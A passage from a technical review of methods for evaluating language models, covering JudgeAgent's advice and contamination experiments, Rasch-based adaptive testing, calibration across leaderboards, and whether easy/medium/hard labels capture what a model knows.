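The gain also depends on how well the target model uses advice. *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues) makes feedback part of the test. Its interviewer comments on the target's responses and asks follow-up questions, so improvement after feedback is evidence about the target. JudgeAgent's validation treats the same improvement as evidence about the evaluator, so it makes sense to compare gains between versions of JudgeAgent on one target, but not across targets.

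### Does the advice help with other questions?

Shi and colleagues ran two checks to address the concern about what they call "cheating information". In one, the target models used the advice to retry both the seed questions and JudgeAgent's new questions, and the gains were similar. This only weakly addresses the concern, because GPT-4.1 also had the answers to the new questions when it wrote the advice.

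Advice consistently helped less on third-round questions. The paper suggests this is because the walk through the context graph has moved away from the seeds' subject by the third round. But every round starts again from the seeds, so third-round questions should be no further from that subject than first-round ones.

The other check is much better. For each MedQA question, Shi and colleagues found other questions that shared a medical concept with it, ignoring uninformative overlaps such as "male" or "2 years". They then gave the target the advice written for those questions, but not the advice written for the question itself.

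| Target | Gain with the question's own advice | Gain with advice from related questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM4-Flash | 9.07 | 7.13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.88 | 5.57 |

About four-fifths of the gain remained. Hints at particular answers would mostly be useless on other questions, so the advice must contain a good deal of knowledge that applies more widely. Heavy overlap between exam questions might explain some of the remaining gain, but probably not all of it.

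The knowledge that transfers could still be ordinary textbook knowledge. A paragraph about duodenal injuries would help many models answer many questions about them, even if no evaluator had first found that the models needed it. Shi and colleagues could test this by giving one target model the advice written for another. If GLM4-Flash improved as much with advice written for GPT-4.1 as with its own, the advice would not be specific to the target's knowledge boundary.

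In the transfer experiment, 9.23% of GLM4-Flash's answers went from right to wrong with a question's own advice, compared with 0.73% in the experiment that removed components. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 3.35% and 0.18%. The transfer experiment used only questions with related ones, but this can't easily explain the difference. Those questions would have to make up no more than about 5% of the full benchmark, even if they accounted for all of GPT-4.1's answers that went from right to wrong there. If they make up more, the same kind of advice had very different effects in the two experiments, and a difference of half a point between two single runs means very little.

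### Memorised seeds and new questions

In their contamination experiment, Shi and colleagues trained three small models on the seed questions. To reduce the effect of luck, they asked each question five times and counted it as correct if the model got it right at least three times. The table gives the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and benchmark | Seeds | New questions, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
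| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B, MedQA | +20.34 | -4.35 | -1.92 | -4.35 |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | +4.82 | -6.23 | -6.78 | -4.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MedQA | +8.27 | -0.04 | +0.34 | -0.04 |
| Llama3-8B, MultiHop-RAG | +39.69 | +1.29 | +0.81 | +0.65 |
| Mistral-7B, MultiHop-RAG | +32.66 | -5.01 | -6.02 | -4.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiHop-RAG | +42.59 | +6.02 | +3.92 | +3.27 |

Training on the test raised accuracy on the seed questions by 5 to 43 points, but changed accuracy on new questions by less than 7 points in either direction. Scores on the new questions alone would therefore not make these models look much more knowledgeable than they are. This is the most convincing of the JudgeAgent experiments because it compares the models' answers directly and doesn't depend on advice.

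However, the protection against memorisation comes from generating new questions, so a fixed-difficulty version would have it too.

Adaptation may make these results harder to interpret. Llama3-8B got more MedQA seeds right after training. By the earlier formula, this would raise the share of batches starting at the hard level from 24% to 56%. If the original and trained models each had their own interview, the trained one faced harder questions. Its accuracy could then fall by 4 points without any loss of knowledge, or a real improvement could go unnoticed. Asking both models the same new questions would remove this ambiguity.

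JudgeAgent's overall score is less protected from contamination than accuracy on the new questions, because seeds make up half of each batch. For example, Llama3-8B's accuracy on unlabelled MultiHop-RAG seeds rose by 39.69 percentage points. Each correct seed is worth 1.5 points and seeds are half of the total, so the overall score rises by about 0.3, out of a possible 1.75, even if the model scores no higher on new questions. A tester who suspects contamination should report the results for new questions separately.

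### Longer interviews and larger batches

Each extra round improved the advice by less than the one before. For GPT-4.1 on MultiHop-RAG, the second round added 1.13 points to the gain and the third added 0.71. Shi and colleagues argue that after three rounds the record contains enough evidence of the target's gaps, and that further questions only confirm it.

The third round added 0.71 points, more than GPT-4.1 gained from adaptive difficulty on MedQA. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ, but for a strong target model, one more question per batch may help as much as choosing the difficulty levels carefully.

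JudgeAgent's harmful advice from batches of nine seeds is more surprising, because nine answers give a much better estimate of a model's general ability than three. At 80% accuracy on unlabelled seeds, the standard error of the starting average falls from about 0.35 points to 0.2, so JudgeAgent would choose its first difficulty level on better evidence.

This is probably because, as Shi and colleagues say, nine seeds cover many subjects and GPT-4.1 can't turn such scattered answers into focused suggestions. So measuring the gain from advice mainly favors records about a few closely related questions. It can't show which batch size locates a model's knowledge boundary most accurately, and the best size for that could be quite different.

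### Predicting answers the evaluator has not seen

An evaluator that has located a target model's knowledge boundary should be able to predict how the target will do on other questions, so a more direct test is to check those predictions. The tester holds out easy, medium and hard questions on each subject from the interview. The evaluator then forecasts the target's chance of success at each level, and the tester compares the forecasts with the target's answers to the held-out questions.

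The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the target's real success rate is p and the forecast is q, the average score is

p(1 - p) + (p - q)²

Lower scores are better. The first term is luck that no evaluator can remove, and the second is the evaluator's error. Suppose a target gets 70% of medium cardiology questions right. A forecast of 70% would score 0.21 on average, and a forecast of 50% would score 0.25. The tester would need about 84 held-out questions for that gap to be twice its standard error, and about 336 to distinguish a forecast of 60% from one of 70% by the same standard.

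The adaptive version should be compared with a fixed-difficulty version, one with randomly assigned levels, and one that uses only the seed questions, all with the same total number of questions. It might not do best at every level, because JudgeAgent never includes both easy and hard new questions in the same batch. For some subjects, it would therefore have to predict success at a level it hadn't tested.

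Such a test would provide evidence for JudgeAgent similar to the evidence for adaptive tests that select stored questions. Ding and colleagues, for example, tested whether AutoJudger gives reliable results with fewer questions, and report that it does on four benchmarks of text and images.

### Recovering a boundary the tester already knows

A tester can also train a model whose knowledge limits they know in advance. They could, for example, invent 200 diseases and train a small model on 120 of them. For some of the 120, the training texts would give only a name and a main symptom, enough to answer easy questions. For others, the texts would also explain how the disease works, which is needed to answer hard questions. After the interview, the tester would count how many of the 80 missing diseases the evaluator found, how many known ones it wrongly listed as missing, and how often it placed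 the limit of the model's knowledge at the right level.

A model may recall a newly trained fact only in the wording of its training text. The tester would therefore have to check the model's knowledge under several wordings before the interview, or the supposedly known boundary would be wrong.

A cheaper test would simulate the target with a short program that answers according to the Rasch model, using an ability that the tester sets. Thousands of simulated interviews would show how closely each rule for choosing difficulty recovers that ability and how many questions it needs. They wouldn't show whether GPT-4.1's "hard" questions are really hard, because the simulated target answers according to each question's assigned difficulty.

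## How can models be compared when each answers different questions?

JudgeAgent writes a new set of questions for each model it tests, and any adaptive test tends to give stronger models harder questions, so the models' percentages of correct answers are not comparable. Suppose language model A gets 50 of 100 questions right, all of difficulty 2, and language model B gets 73 of 100 right, all of difficulty -1. B has the higher score, but the Rasch formula gives A the higher ability. Under that formula, a model that gets half its questions right has an ability equal to their difficulty, so A's ability is 2. B's 73% puts its ability 1 unit above the difficulty of its questions, at 0. If the two swapped tests, A would get about 95% right and B about 12%.

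Percentages from an adaptive test can misrank real models too. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave 38 language models an adaptive medical test and then all 2,815 questions in the bank it drew from. In the adaptive test, Qwen2.5-14B got 18 of 25 questions right (72%) and the larger Qwen2.5-72B got 18 of 32 (56%). On the full bank, the smaller model got 64% and the larger one 73%. Luck probably played a part, because the adaptive tests were so short. But adaptive tests choose questions that tend to move every model towards the same percentage, so there is little reason to expect the percentages to rank models correctly.

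### Separating ability from difficulty

The calculation for A and B works only if the tester already knows how hard the questions are. Success rates alone don't provide this, because a question looks easy if only strong models have answered it.

The Rasch model offers a way round the problem. Take two questions and look only at the language models that got exactly one of them right. For any such model,

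P(first right, second wrong) / P(first wrong, second right) = exp(difficulty of second - difficulty of first)

The model's ability cancels out. If 60 models got only the first question right and 22 got only the second right, the ratio is about 2.7. Its natural logarithm is about 1, so the second question is about 1 unit harder. The difference would be the same for a group of much stronger models, although fewer of them would get exactly one right.

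Software estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together by searching for the values that make all the answers most probable. The tester can then keep the difficulties fixed and estimate a new model's ability from whichever questions it has answered.

Adjusting for question difficulty doesn't change the ranking when all models answer the same questions, because the Rasch model then ranks them by the number they got right. On Civil Comments, a dataset about offensive comments, Truong and colleagues found that Rasch ability estimates and average scores correlated at 0.99 and gave identical rankings.

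### One adaptive test, step by step

A calibrated adaptive test needs a starting assumption about the target's ability, since otherwise a single correct answer would give an infinite estimate (the higher the ability, the more probable a correct answer). A common choice is that abilities are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Under the Rasch model, the most probable ability is then the one that satisfies

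ability = correct answers so far - correct answers expected at that ability

Suppose the bank has a question at every difficulty, and a target gets its first two questions right and the third wrong.

| Question | Difficulty | Answer | Correct so far | Expected at the new estimate | New estimate | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | Right | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
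| 2 | 0.40 | Right | 2 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.74 | Wrong | 2 | 1.55 | 0.45 | 0.76 |

The fourth question would have a difficulty of 0.45. Each question's difficulty matches the current estimate because Fisher information is greatest there. The standard error is 1/√(1 + information so far), where the 1 comes from the starting assumption. If the test stops at a standard error of 0.3, it needs at least 41 questions.

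JudgeAgent's running score can settle at 1 for target models of quite different ability, but the estimate here gets closer to the target model's ability with every answer, provided the question difficulties are correct.

### Do ability estimates carry over to other questions?

The numbers below come from the published version of Truong and colleagues' paper, not the earlier preprint. The published version covers 183 models and 78,712 questions.

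In one experiment, they picked a language model at random and drew two separate sets of 50 questions. They estimated the model's ability from one set, then used that estimate and the calibrated difficulties to predict its answers to the other. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a question the model got right had a higher predicted probability of a correct answer than one it got wrong. For example, suppose the predictions were 80%, 60% and 40% for three questions it got right, and 50% and 30% for two it got wrong. Five of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5.

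The Rasch predictions had an average AUC of 0.78, compared with an AUC of 0.5 for the model's plain average on the first set.

This result is evidence for the difficulty estimates, not the ability estimates. A plain average predicts the same probability for every question, so it can't rank them, and its AUC has to be about 0.5 however well it measures the model. Changing the Rasch ability estimate doesn't affect the ranking either, because it moves all the predictions up or down together. If Truong and colleagues calculated AUC for one model at a time, as their description suggests, any ability estimate would have given an AUC of 0.78.

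Another of their experiments addresses the question better. For each dataset, they drew 50 sets of 100 easy questions and 50 sets of 100 hard ones, and used them to score a language model left out of the calibration. The Rasch estimates were consistent with the model's ability on the whole dataset, but the plain averages, converted to the same scale, were often far off. This is the situation of models A and B above.

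A common scale also lets a tester track one product over time. On the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, four versions of GPT-3.5 had abilities of 0.79 (version 0301), 0.99 (0613), 0.02 (1106) and -0.63 (0125). OpenAI released version 0125 in January 2024, so the scores fell with each new version after June 2023. Truong and colleagues mistakenly date version 0125 to January 2023 and conclude that safety improved until June of that year.

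### How much can choosing the questions save?

To measure the benefit of adaptive selection, Truong and colleagues simulated 200 test-takers and counted the questions needed to reach a reliability of 95%. Reliability is 1 minus the average squared standard error divided by the variance of the estimated abilities. Compared with random selection, adaptive selection needed 50% fewer questions on average and up to 82% fewer on some datasets. (The preprint gives 53% and 86%.)

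Unlike real models, simulated test-takers follow the Rasch formula exactly. The one reported test with a real model used Llama 3.1 8B, which was left out of the calibration, on Civil Comments. Over the first 200 questions, adaptive selection gave ability estimates much closer to the full-dataset estimate than random selection did.

On AIR-Bench, the simulated adaptive test reached 95% reliability after 31 questions, which seems too few. A Rasch question gives at most 0.25 units of information, so the standard error after 31 questions is at least 0.36. If abilities have a standard deviation of 1, as Truong and colleagues specify, 95% reliability takes at least 76 questions. The ability estimates must have been much more spread out than the true abilities, which inflates this measure of reliability.

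Truong and colleagues also repeated the test with a small bank, which failed to reach 95%. This bank had 50 questions according to the published version, while the preprint says 50 in one place and 400 in another, which was the limit on questions per test-taker. They cite the small bank's failure as a reason to generate questions. But an adaptive test that may ask 50 questions from a bank of 50 ends up asking all of them, so it can't choose which to ask. The result doesn't show whether a bank of several hundred would have been enough.

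The possible saving depends on how many of the bank's questions match the target's ability. The Rasch formula gives the average information from a random question, which can be used to calculate the most that perfect matching could save. The table assumes that the difficulties follow a normal distribution centred on the target's ability.

| Standard deviation of the difficulties | Average information from a random question | Largest possible saving |
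| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.207 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.151 | 39% |
| 3 | 0.115 | 54% |

If most questions are already near the target's level, random selection is nearly as good as adaptive selection. Adaptive selection saves more questions when the target is unusually strong or weak. If question difficulty has a standard deviation of 1, adaptive selection could use 54% fewer questions for a target 2 units above the average difficulty, as long as the bank has enough questions at the target's level.

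Adaptive tests can save more questions if the questions also differ in discrimination, meaning how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. However, a fixed test can also use the most discriminating questions.

### ATLAS

In the largest of these studies, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) calibrated five benchmarks for their system, ATLAS, using the answers of more than 3,000 language models from a public leaderboard. Their item response model gives each question a difficulty, a discrimination and a minimum success rate to allow for guessing. They dropped questions that nearly every model got right and those that barely distinguished better models from worse ones.

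ATLAS starts with a question of roughly average difficulty. It then picks each new question at random from the five most informative ones, so that it doesn't rely on the same few for every model. It asks at least 30 questions and at most 500, stopping between those limits if the standard error reaches a chosen value.

The table compares 100 random questions to ATLAS with a target standard error of 0.1. The errors are average distances from the results on the full bank.

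| Benchmark | ATLAS questions | Ability error, random | Ability error, ATLAS | Accuracy error, random | Accuracy error, ATLAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.167 | 0.155 | 4.9 points | 4.8 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.103 | 0.064 | 2.1 points | 2.3 points |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.240 | 0.157 | 2.4 points | 2.0 points |

ATLAS estimates a model's accuracy on the whole benchmark hardly more precisely than 100 random questions do, but it uses 30% to 59% fewer questions. The error from a random sample shrinks with the square root of the sample's size, so 41 random HellaSwag questions would give an error of about 3.7 points, compared with 2.0 for ATLAS.

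The stopping rule overstates the precision of the ability estimates. If the standard error were 0.1, the average error in ability would be about 0.08, but it was about twice that on WinoGrande and HellaSwag.

Li and colleagues also argue that ability ranks models better than accuracy does. Two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande had abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because one did better on the harder questions. When they split the WinoGrande questions randomly into halves, the two ability rankings correlated at 0.981 and the two accuracy rankings at 0.943. On the other four benchmarks, the correlation was higher for ability by about 0.01 or less. They report that 23% to 31% of models move by more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy, but ten places is a small move in a list of over 3,000.

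### Where random selection does as well

AutoJudger is the clearest case of difficulty matching that doesn't help. In the preprint, Ding and colleagues estimated Rasch difficulties from 60 models that handle images and text, then tested 17 others on 5% of each benchmark. AutoJudger considers only questions that the model being tested has a 20% to 80% chance of answering correctly. From these, it picks the five least similar in content to those already asked, and an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B chooses one. The agent also keeps a table of the tested model's results by subject.

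One baseline selects the question whose difficulty is closest to the target's estimated ability. The table shows the percentage of model pairs that each method ranked in the same order as the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Random | Closest difficulty | AutoJudger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI2D | 93.8% | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| MMMU | 81.5% | 82.4% | 87.9% |
| MMT-Bench | 85.9% | 88.2% | 92.1% |
| SEED-Bench | 92.7% | 91.9% | 90.7% |

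Matching by difficulty alone did worse than random selection on two benchmarks and slightly better on the other two. With 17 models there are 136 pairs, so one pair is worth 0.7 percentage points and most of these differences amount to between one and three pairs. AutoJudger itself was clearly better on MMMU and MMT-Bench, where it also takes account of a question's subject. A random sample covers a benchmark's subjects in roughly the right proportions, while a rule that looks only at difficulty may not. (In the July 2026 version, the agent is called A2-Judger.)

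The savings reported for adaptive tests can mislead because a short random test would save nearly as much. In Zheng and colleagues' study of medical questions, the adaptive test used 37 questions on average, or 1.3% of the bank, and cut the time per model from nearly seven hours to about eight minutes. In their simulations, however, reaching a standard error of 0.316 took 58 questions with adaptive selection and 89 with random selection, or about 2% and 3% of the bank.

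With real models, the adaptive estimates had a typical error of 0.150. Random tests of the same length had an error of 0.174, even though Zheng and colleagues averaged 100 of them for each model, which removes most of the effect of chance. The random tests underestimated the strongest models and placed o1, which ranked first on the full question bank, third.

The paper also reports that the adaptive test ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full bank. This is hard to believe. Fourteen pairs of neighbours in the full ranking differ in ability by 0.02 or less, so errors of 0.150 should swap nearly half of them. The chance of getting every pair right is below one in 10,000. The abilities in the paper's table also fit poorly with the answers. For example, o1-mini got 37 of 42 questions right and Kimi K2 got 31 of 41, yet both have an adaptive estimate of 1.43. Sorting the adaptive estimates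 separately from the model names would produce this pattern. If that happened, the reported error of 0.150 and the correlation of 0.988 with the full bank also overstate the adaptive test's accuracy.

### Answers with partial credit

Many tasks, such as writing a summary, are scored between 0 and 1 rather than marked right or wrong. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) adapted the Rasch formula to such scores. Their version gives the expected score, μ, and actual scores vary around it with variance k × μ(1 - μ), where k measures how noisy the scoring is. They take the information from a question to be μ(1 - μ)/k, so the most informative question is still one where the expected score is 0.5.

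One adaptive test ranks several models at once. It keeps questioning models that are close together and stops questioning those it has already separated with 95% confidence. If two models would both help settle a comparison, it favours the one that is cheaper to run.

The researchers used 21 models. They calibrated on 17 at a time and ranked the other four using about 20 questions per model. Across nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, they measured Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

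| Method | Average τ | Average τ with unfamiliar model families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Fixed set of the most discriminating questions | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Random | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Random selection beat the adaptive test in two of the nine cases. The fixed set did nearly as well as the adaptive test on average, which suggests that much of the benefit came from avoiding poor questions. But when the tests were calibrated on OpenAI, Llama and Gemini models and then used to rank models from other families, the fixed set nearly reversed the correct order on TruthfulQA. The adaptive test still ranked those models fairly well, with a τ of 0.57 or 0.87 depending on the scoring method.

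The adaptive test was 99% accurate on the pairs of models it could rank with confidence, but 51% of pairs were too close to call, compared with 26% when every model answered every question.

### What calibration costs

An adaptive test must first be calibrated on a large number of answers. Balkır and colleagues estimate that theirs makes up for these after about 70 evaluations, compared with running the full benchmark each time. This is consistent with their having run 68 full evaluations (17 models at four settings each), since each later test saves about 98% of one. A random sample needs no calibration, so an adaptive test of the same length always requires more answers in total, and its only possible advantage is greater accuracy.

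The number of models also limits how precisely question difficulties can be estimated. The table applies the earlier rule of 2/√n, where n is the number of test-takers.

| Study | Test-takers used for calibration | Best possible standard error of a difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoJudger | 60 models | 0.26 |
| Truong and colleagues | 183 models | 0.15 |
| ATLAS | Over 3,000 models | 0.04 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Over 40,000 medical students | 0.01 |

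The real errors are larger because many models on public leaderboards are variants of one another and make the same mistakes, so 3,000 of them provide less information than 3,000 unrelated ones. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) points out that asking one model the same question repeatedly also doesn't create new test-takers.

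Zheng and colleagues avoided the shortage of models by using question difficulties calibrated on people. Their question bank is secret, which reduces the risk of contamination. But a question that is hard for medical students may be easy for a language model, or vice versa. The adaptive scores correlated at about 0.83 with scores on 141 open-ended medical questions, so the human difficulties are at least good enough for a rough ranking.

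### Models stronger than the calibrated range

Testers most want to measure new frontier models, but these are often the models whose ability is hardest to estimate. In Zheng and colleagues' bank, the hardest question has a difficulty of 1.44, while o1 has an ability of 2.25. At that difficulty, o1 would still have a 69% chance of correctly answering a question of typical discrimination. In the adaptive test, o1 got 90% of its questions right, about the same as on the whole bank, so the test evidently ran out of questions at its level. The test needed 73 questions to reach the required precision for o1, compared with 23 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose ability is close to the middle of the bank.

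*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem. Its system, Fluid Benchmarking, tracks language models during training with a fixed number of adaptively chosen questions, using difficulties estimated from the answers of 102 models. If a new model is better than all 102, the test soon reaches the questions that none of them answered correctly. Those questions can't be ranked by difficulty, because the calibration data contain only wrong answers to them. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the calibration regularly.

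Some of the questions that every language model fails have wrong answer keys. As Land and Bikel explain, the simpler item response models have to treat such a question as very difficult or poorly discriminating. A Rasch model can adjust only difficulty, so it would rate the question among the hardest, and an adaptive test would then give it to the strongest language models. If 20 questions in a bank of 1,000 have wrong keys, they make up only 2% of the bank. But if all 20 are among the 50 rated hardest, they make up 40% of the questions meant for the strongest models. An adaptive test based on an item response model that also estimates discrimination would mostly avoid them, because they carry little information.

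Li and colleagues measured how quickly a calibration goes out of date. On ARC, a set of school science questions, they calibrated with 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The average error in estimated ability was 31% to 50% higher than for a random split of models, depending on the stopping rule. Most of the later models were presumably not much more capable than the earlier ones, so the error could be much larger for a frontier model of late 2026.

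### Anchor questions

A freshly written question has no calibration, and recalibrating from scratch creates a new scale, whose zero point may differ from the old one's.

Two separate calibrations can be put on the same scale if they share some questions, called anchors. Suppose two laboratories each set the average ability of their models to 0, and both use the same 20 anchors. The anchors have an average difficulty of -0.5 at the first laboratory and 0.3 at the second, because the first has stronger models. Adding 0.8 to the first laboratory's abilities and difficulties puts them on the second's scale. A model with an ability of 1 at the first laboratory then has an ability of 1.8, which is higher than that of a model at 1.5 in the second.

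If each anchor's difficulty has a standard error of 0.2 at both laboratories, the error in the shift is only about 0.06. Contamination is the bigger danger. If the second laboratory's models had memorised some of the anchors, so that the anchors looked 1 unit easier there, the shift would be -0.2 and the first laboratory's model would wrongly rank below the second's.

Separate sets of questions can also be linked through models that answered all of them. Li and colleagues had too many questions to calibrate together, so they split each benchmark into sets of at least 100 questions and calibrated each set separately. Because every model had answered every question, the researchers could shift and stretch the separate scales until they agreed.

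New questions can be added to the scale in a similar way. Several models answer the anchors, which establishes the models' abilities, and then answer the new questions, which establishes those questions' difficulties. JudgeAgent's seed questions could serve as anchors, because every target answers them. Suppose its four targets also answered the same 400 generated "hard" questions. Four answers are too few to estimate the difficulty of any single question well, but the 1,600 answers together would give the level's average difficulty to within about 0.1 units, which is precise enough to check whether the level deserves its extra points.

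### Joint calibration

A tester can fit all the answers in one joint calibration, leaving gaps where a model didn't answer a question, instead of linking two calibrations afterwards. Takayama and Shimizu did this for two public leaderboards that both use MMLU. The Open LLM Leaderboard contributed 6,465 models and HELM, a Stanford project, contributed 57. Another 22 were on both, and each of those has a single ability per subject.

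The difficulty is that the leaderboards record answers differently. HELM records right or wrong, while the Open LLM Leaderboard records the probability that a model gives to the correct option. Takayama and Shimizu treat a probability of 0.7 as a fractional response, equivalent to 0.7 of a right answer and 0.3 of a wrong one. For each response q and predicted success rate μ, the fit minimises

-(q × log(μ) + (1 - q) × log(1 - μ))

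When q is 1 or 0, this is the usual formula for right and wrong answers, so one calculation can use both kinds of record.

Calibration can require fewer models when responses are fractional, such as probabilities, because they vary less by chance than right-or-wrong answers. In simulations that began with 100 models giving right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 models with probabilities improved the difficulty estimates slightly more than adding 100 with right-or-wrong answers. When the simulations began with 100 models with probabilities, adding a few with right-or-wrong answers made the estimates less precise, because the calculation gave the noisier answers equal weight.

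The 22 shared models provide a check on real data. Their estimated abilities tended to be higher from HELM's records than from the Open LLM Leaderboard's. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every question, averaging those probabilities gives it a score of 60%, while marking its most probable option right or wrong gives it 100%. When Takayama and Shimizu converted the probabilities into right and wrong answers this way, most of the overall gap in accuracy disappeared, but differences in both directions remained for individual models and subjects. The leaderboards also used different prompts. Joint calibration can put two tests on one scale, but the abilities are comparable only if both tests ask and score their questions in much the same way.

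## Do easy, medium and hard describe what a model knows?

A test with three difficulty levels assumes that a language model that can answer the hard questions on a subject can also answer the easier ones. This assumption lets JudgeAgent skip easy questions when the running score is above 1. The Rasch model makes a similar assumption about probabilities, that questions have the same order of difficulty for every language model. A strong language model will still miss an occasional easy question by chance, so a single miss is weak evidence against the assumption. The assumption is wrong if a language model does worse on a group of questions labelled easy than on a group labelled hard.

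This can happen because a question can be difficult in at least two ways. It may need a lot of reasoning or depend on a fact that rarely appears in the training data. JudgeAgent's prompts rank questions by the thinking they require, from recall to analysis, and not by how well known the facts are.

### Four questions about insulin

The four questions below are all on one subject, and JudgeAgent's instructions would make the top row easy and the bottom row hard.

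| | Common fact | Rare fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall (easy) | Which organ makes insulin? | In which year did Pfizer announce that it would stop selling Exubera, an inhaled insulin? |
| Reasoning (hard) | A patient takes her usual insulin but skips lunch, and becomes shaky and confused. What does she need first? | A patient who uses Exubera starts smoking. Which side effect becomes more likely? |

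Suppose a model answers "the pancreas" and "sugar" but doesn't know that Pfizer discontinued Exubera in 2007, or that smokers' lungs absorb more of the drug, which raises their risk of low blood sugar. The model has then answered a hard question correctly but missed an easy one.

If the model gets one of three unlabelled seed questions right, its running score is 0.5 and the next question is easy. The random walk through the reference texts determines whether that question is about a common fact or a rare one. If it's about the pancreas, the score rises to 2.5/4, or 0.63, and the next question is medium. If it's about the date, the score falls to 1.5/4, or 0.38, and the next question is easy again. Either way, the batch ends before JudgeAgent asks a hard question, so the model's ability to reason about a skipped lunch isn't tested.

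If the model gets all three seeds right, the next question is hard. Answering the one about lunch correctly raises the score to 6.5/4, or 1.63, and the batch ends without any easy questions. JudgeAgent therefore misses that the model doesn't know the date. The model would look weak in one batch and strong in the other, although its knowledge of insulin is the same in both.

The labels would work well for a model that has memorised a lot but reasons badly, because it would get the top row right and the bottom row wrong.

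### How much rarity matters

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on rare facts. The researchers tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to find out whether a model that gets a fact wrong has never stored it or can't retrieve it. They count a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it after seeing the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, and as recalled if the model can also usually answer each of four ordinary questions about it. They collected eight responses to each question.

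The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro on facts from the most-read and least-read fifths of the pages.

| | Most-read pages | Least-read pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without reasoning first | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Encoded facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Without reasoning, the model therefore recalled about 84% of all the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones. If we treat each fact as a single question, that gap is about 1.3 units on the Rasch scale, almost as large as the 1.5 units between easy and hard QuALITY questions for Qwen3. But these questions require only simple recall, so JudgeAgent would label them all easy.

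The number of visits to a page is only a rough guide to how well known a fact on it is. Seyler, Yahya and Berberich (2016), in *Knowledge Questions from Knowledge Graphs*, point out that few people would think of Barack Obama, despite his fame, if asked which president from Illinois won a Grammy. Calderon and colleagues would class that fact as popular because Obama's page gets many visits. The effect of rarity may therefore be larger than they report.

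A question's direction also affects its difficulty. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when it was reversed. For example, a model might know where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club. When Calderon and colleagues offered multiple-choice answers, the reversed questions were no harder. A program that makes an easy question by blanking out one end of a sentence can therefore change its difficulty considerably by blanking out the other.

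Models are also less accurate about rare subjects than popular ones when they write longer texts. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5 had factual accuracy scores of 0.74 to 0.88 for popular entities and 0.50 to 0.63 for rare ones.

However, popularity doesn't affect every model the same way. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compares three models on 600 entities, 200 each of low, middle and high popularity. Precision is the share of a model's statements that are correct, and recall is the share of the known facts that it produces.

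| Model | Precision, low to high popularity | Recall, low to high popularity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.69, 0.64, 0.62 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.37, 0.43, 0.48 | 0.35, 0.37, 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.46, 0.43, 0.43 | 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 |

DeepSeek's statements were more accurate when the entity was popular, but GPT-5.4's were less accurate, perhaps because it attempted more of the obscure details. Labeling questions by popularity would therefore help, but it wouldn't put them in the same order of difficulty for every model.

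Larger models don't improve equally on rare and common facts either. *LMEnt* (2025) describes a set of small models whose training texts are known exactly. The larger models in the set were better at facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but hardly any better at rarer ones. This can't hold at every size, since Gemini 3 Pro encodes nearly all the rare facts in Calderon and colleagues' test. Still, a larger model's advantage over a smaller one on common facts may not tell us much about its advantage on rare ones.

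### Failures on easy questions

Models that solve very hard problems can fail simple ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and editing tasks. The study rated difficulty by the percentage of people expected to fail, and worded each task in 15 ways.

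All the models did worse as difficulty for humans rose, so human difficulty was a useful guide. But the models made mistakes at almost every level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. That pattern is hard to reconcile with a single scale, because under the Rasch formula, a gain in ability that raises success on hard questions from 50% to 73% would also raise success on easier ones from 80% to 92%.

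Some of the "easy" questions weren't very easy, though. Of the three geography examples printed, the one with the lowest difficulty rating, 92 out of 100, asks for the largest city within 27 km of Toronto. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by newer models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These anecdotes show that the failures still happened in late 2024, but not how often.

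A stricter test uses pairs of questions in which the harder one contains the easier one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made 732 such pairs for *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*. In one pair, the easy question asks how many bedrooms two houses have in total if each has three. The hard question adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the total number of windows.

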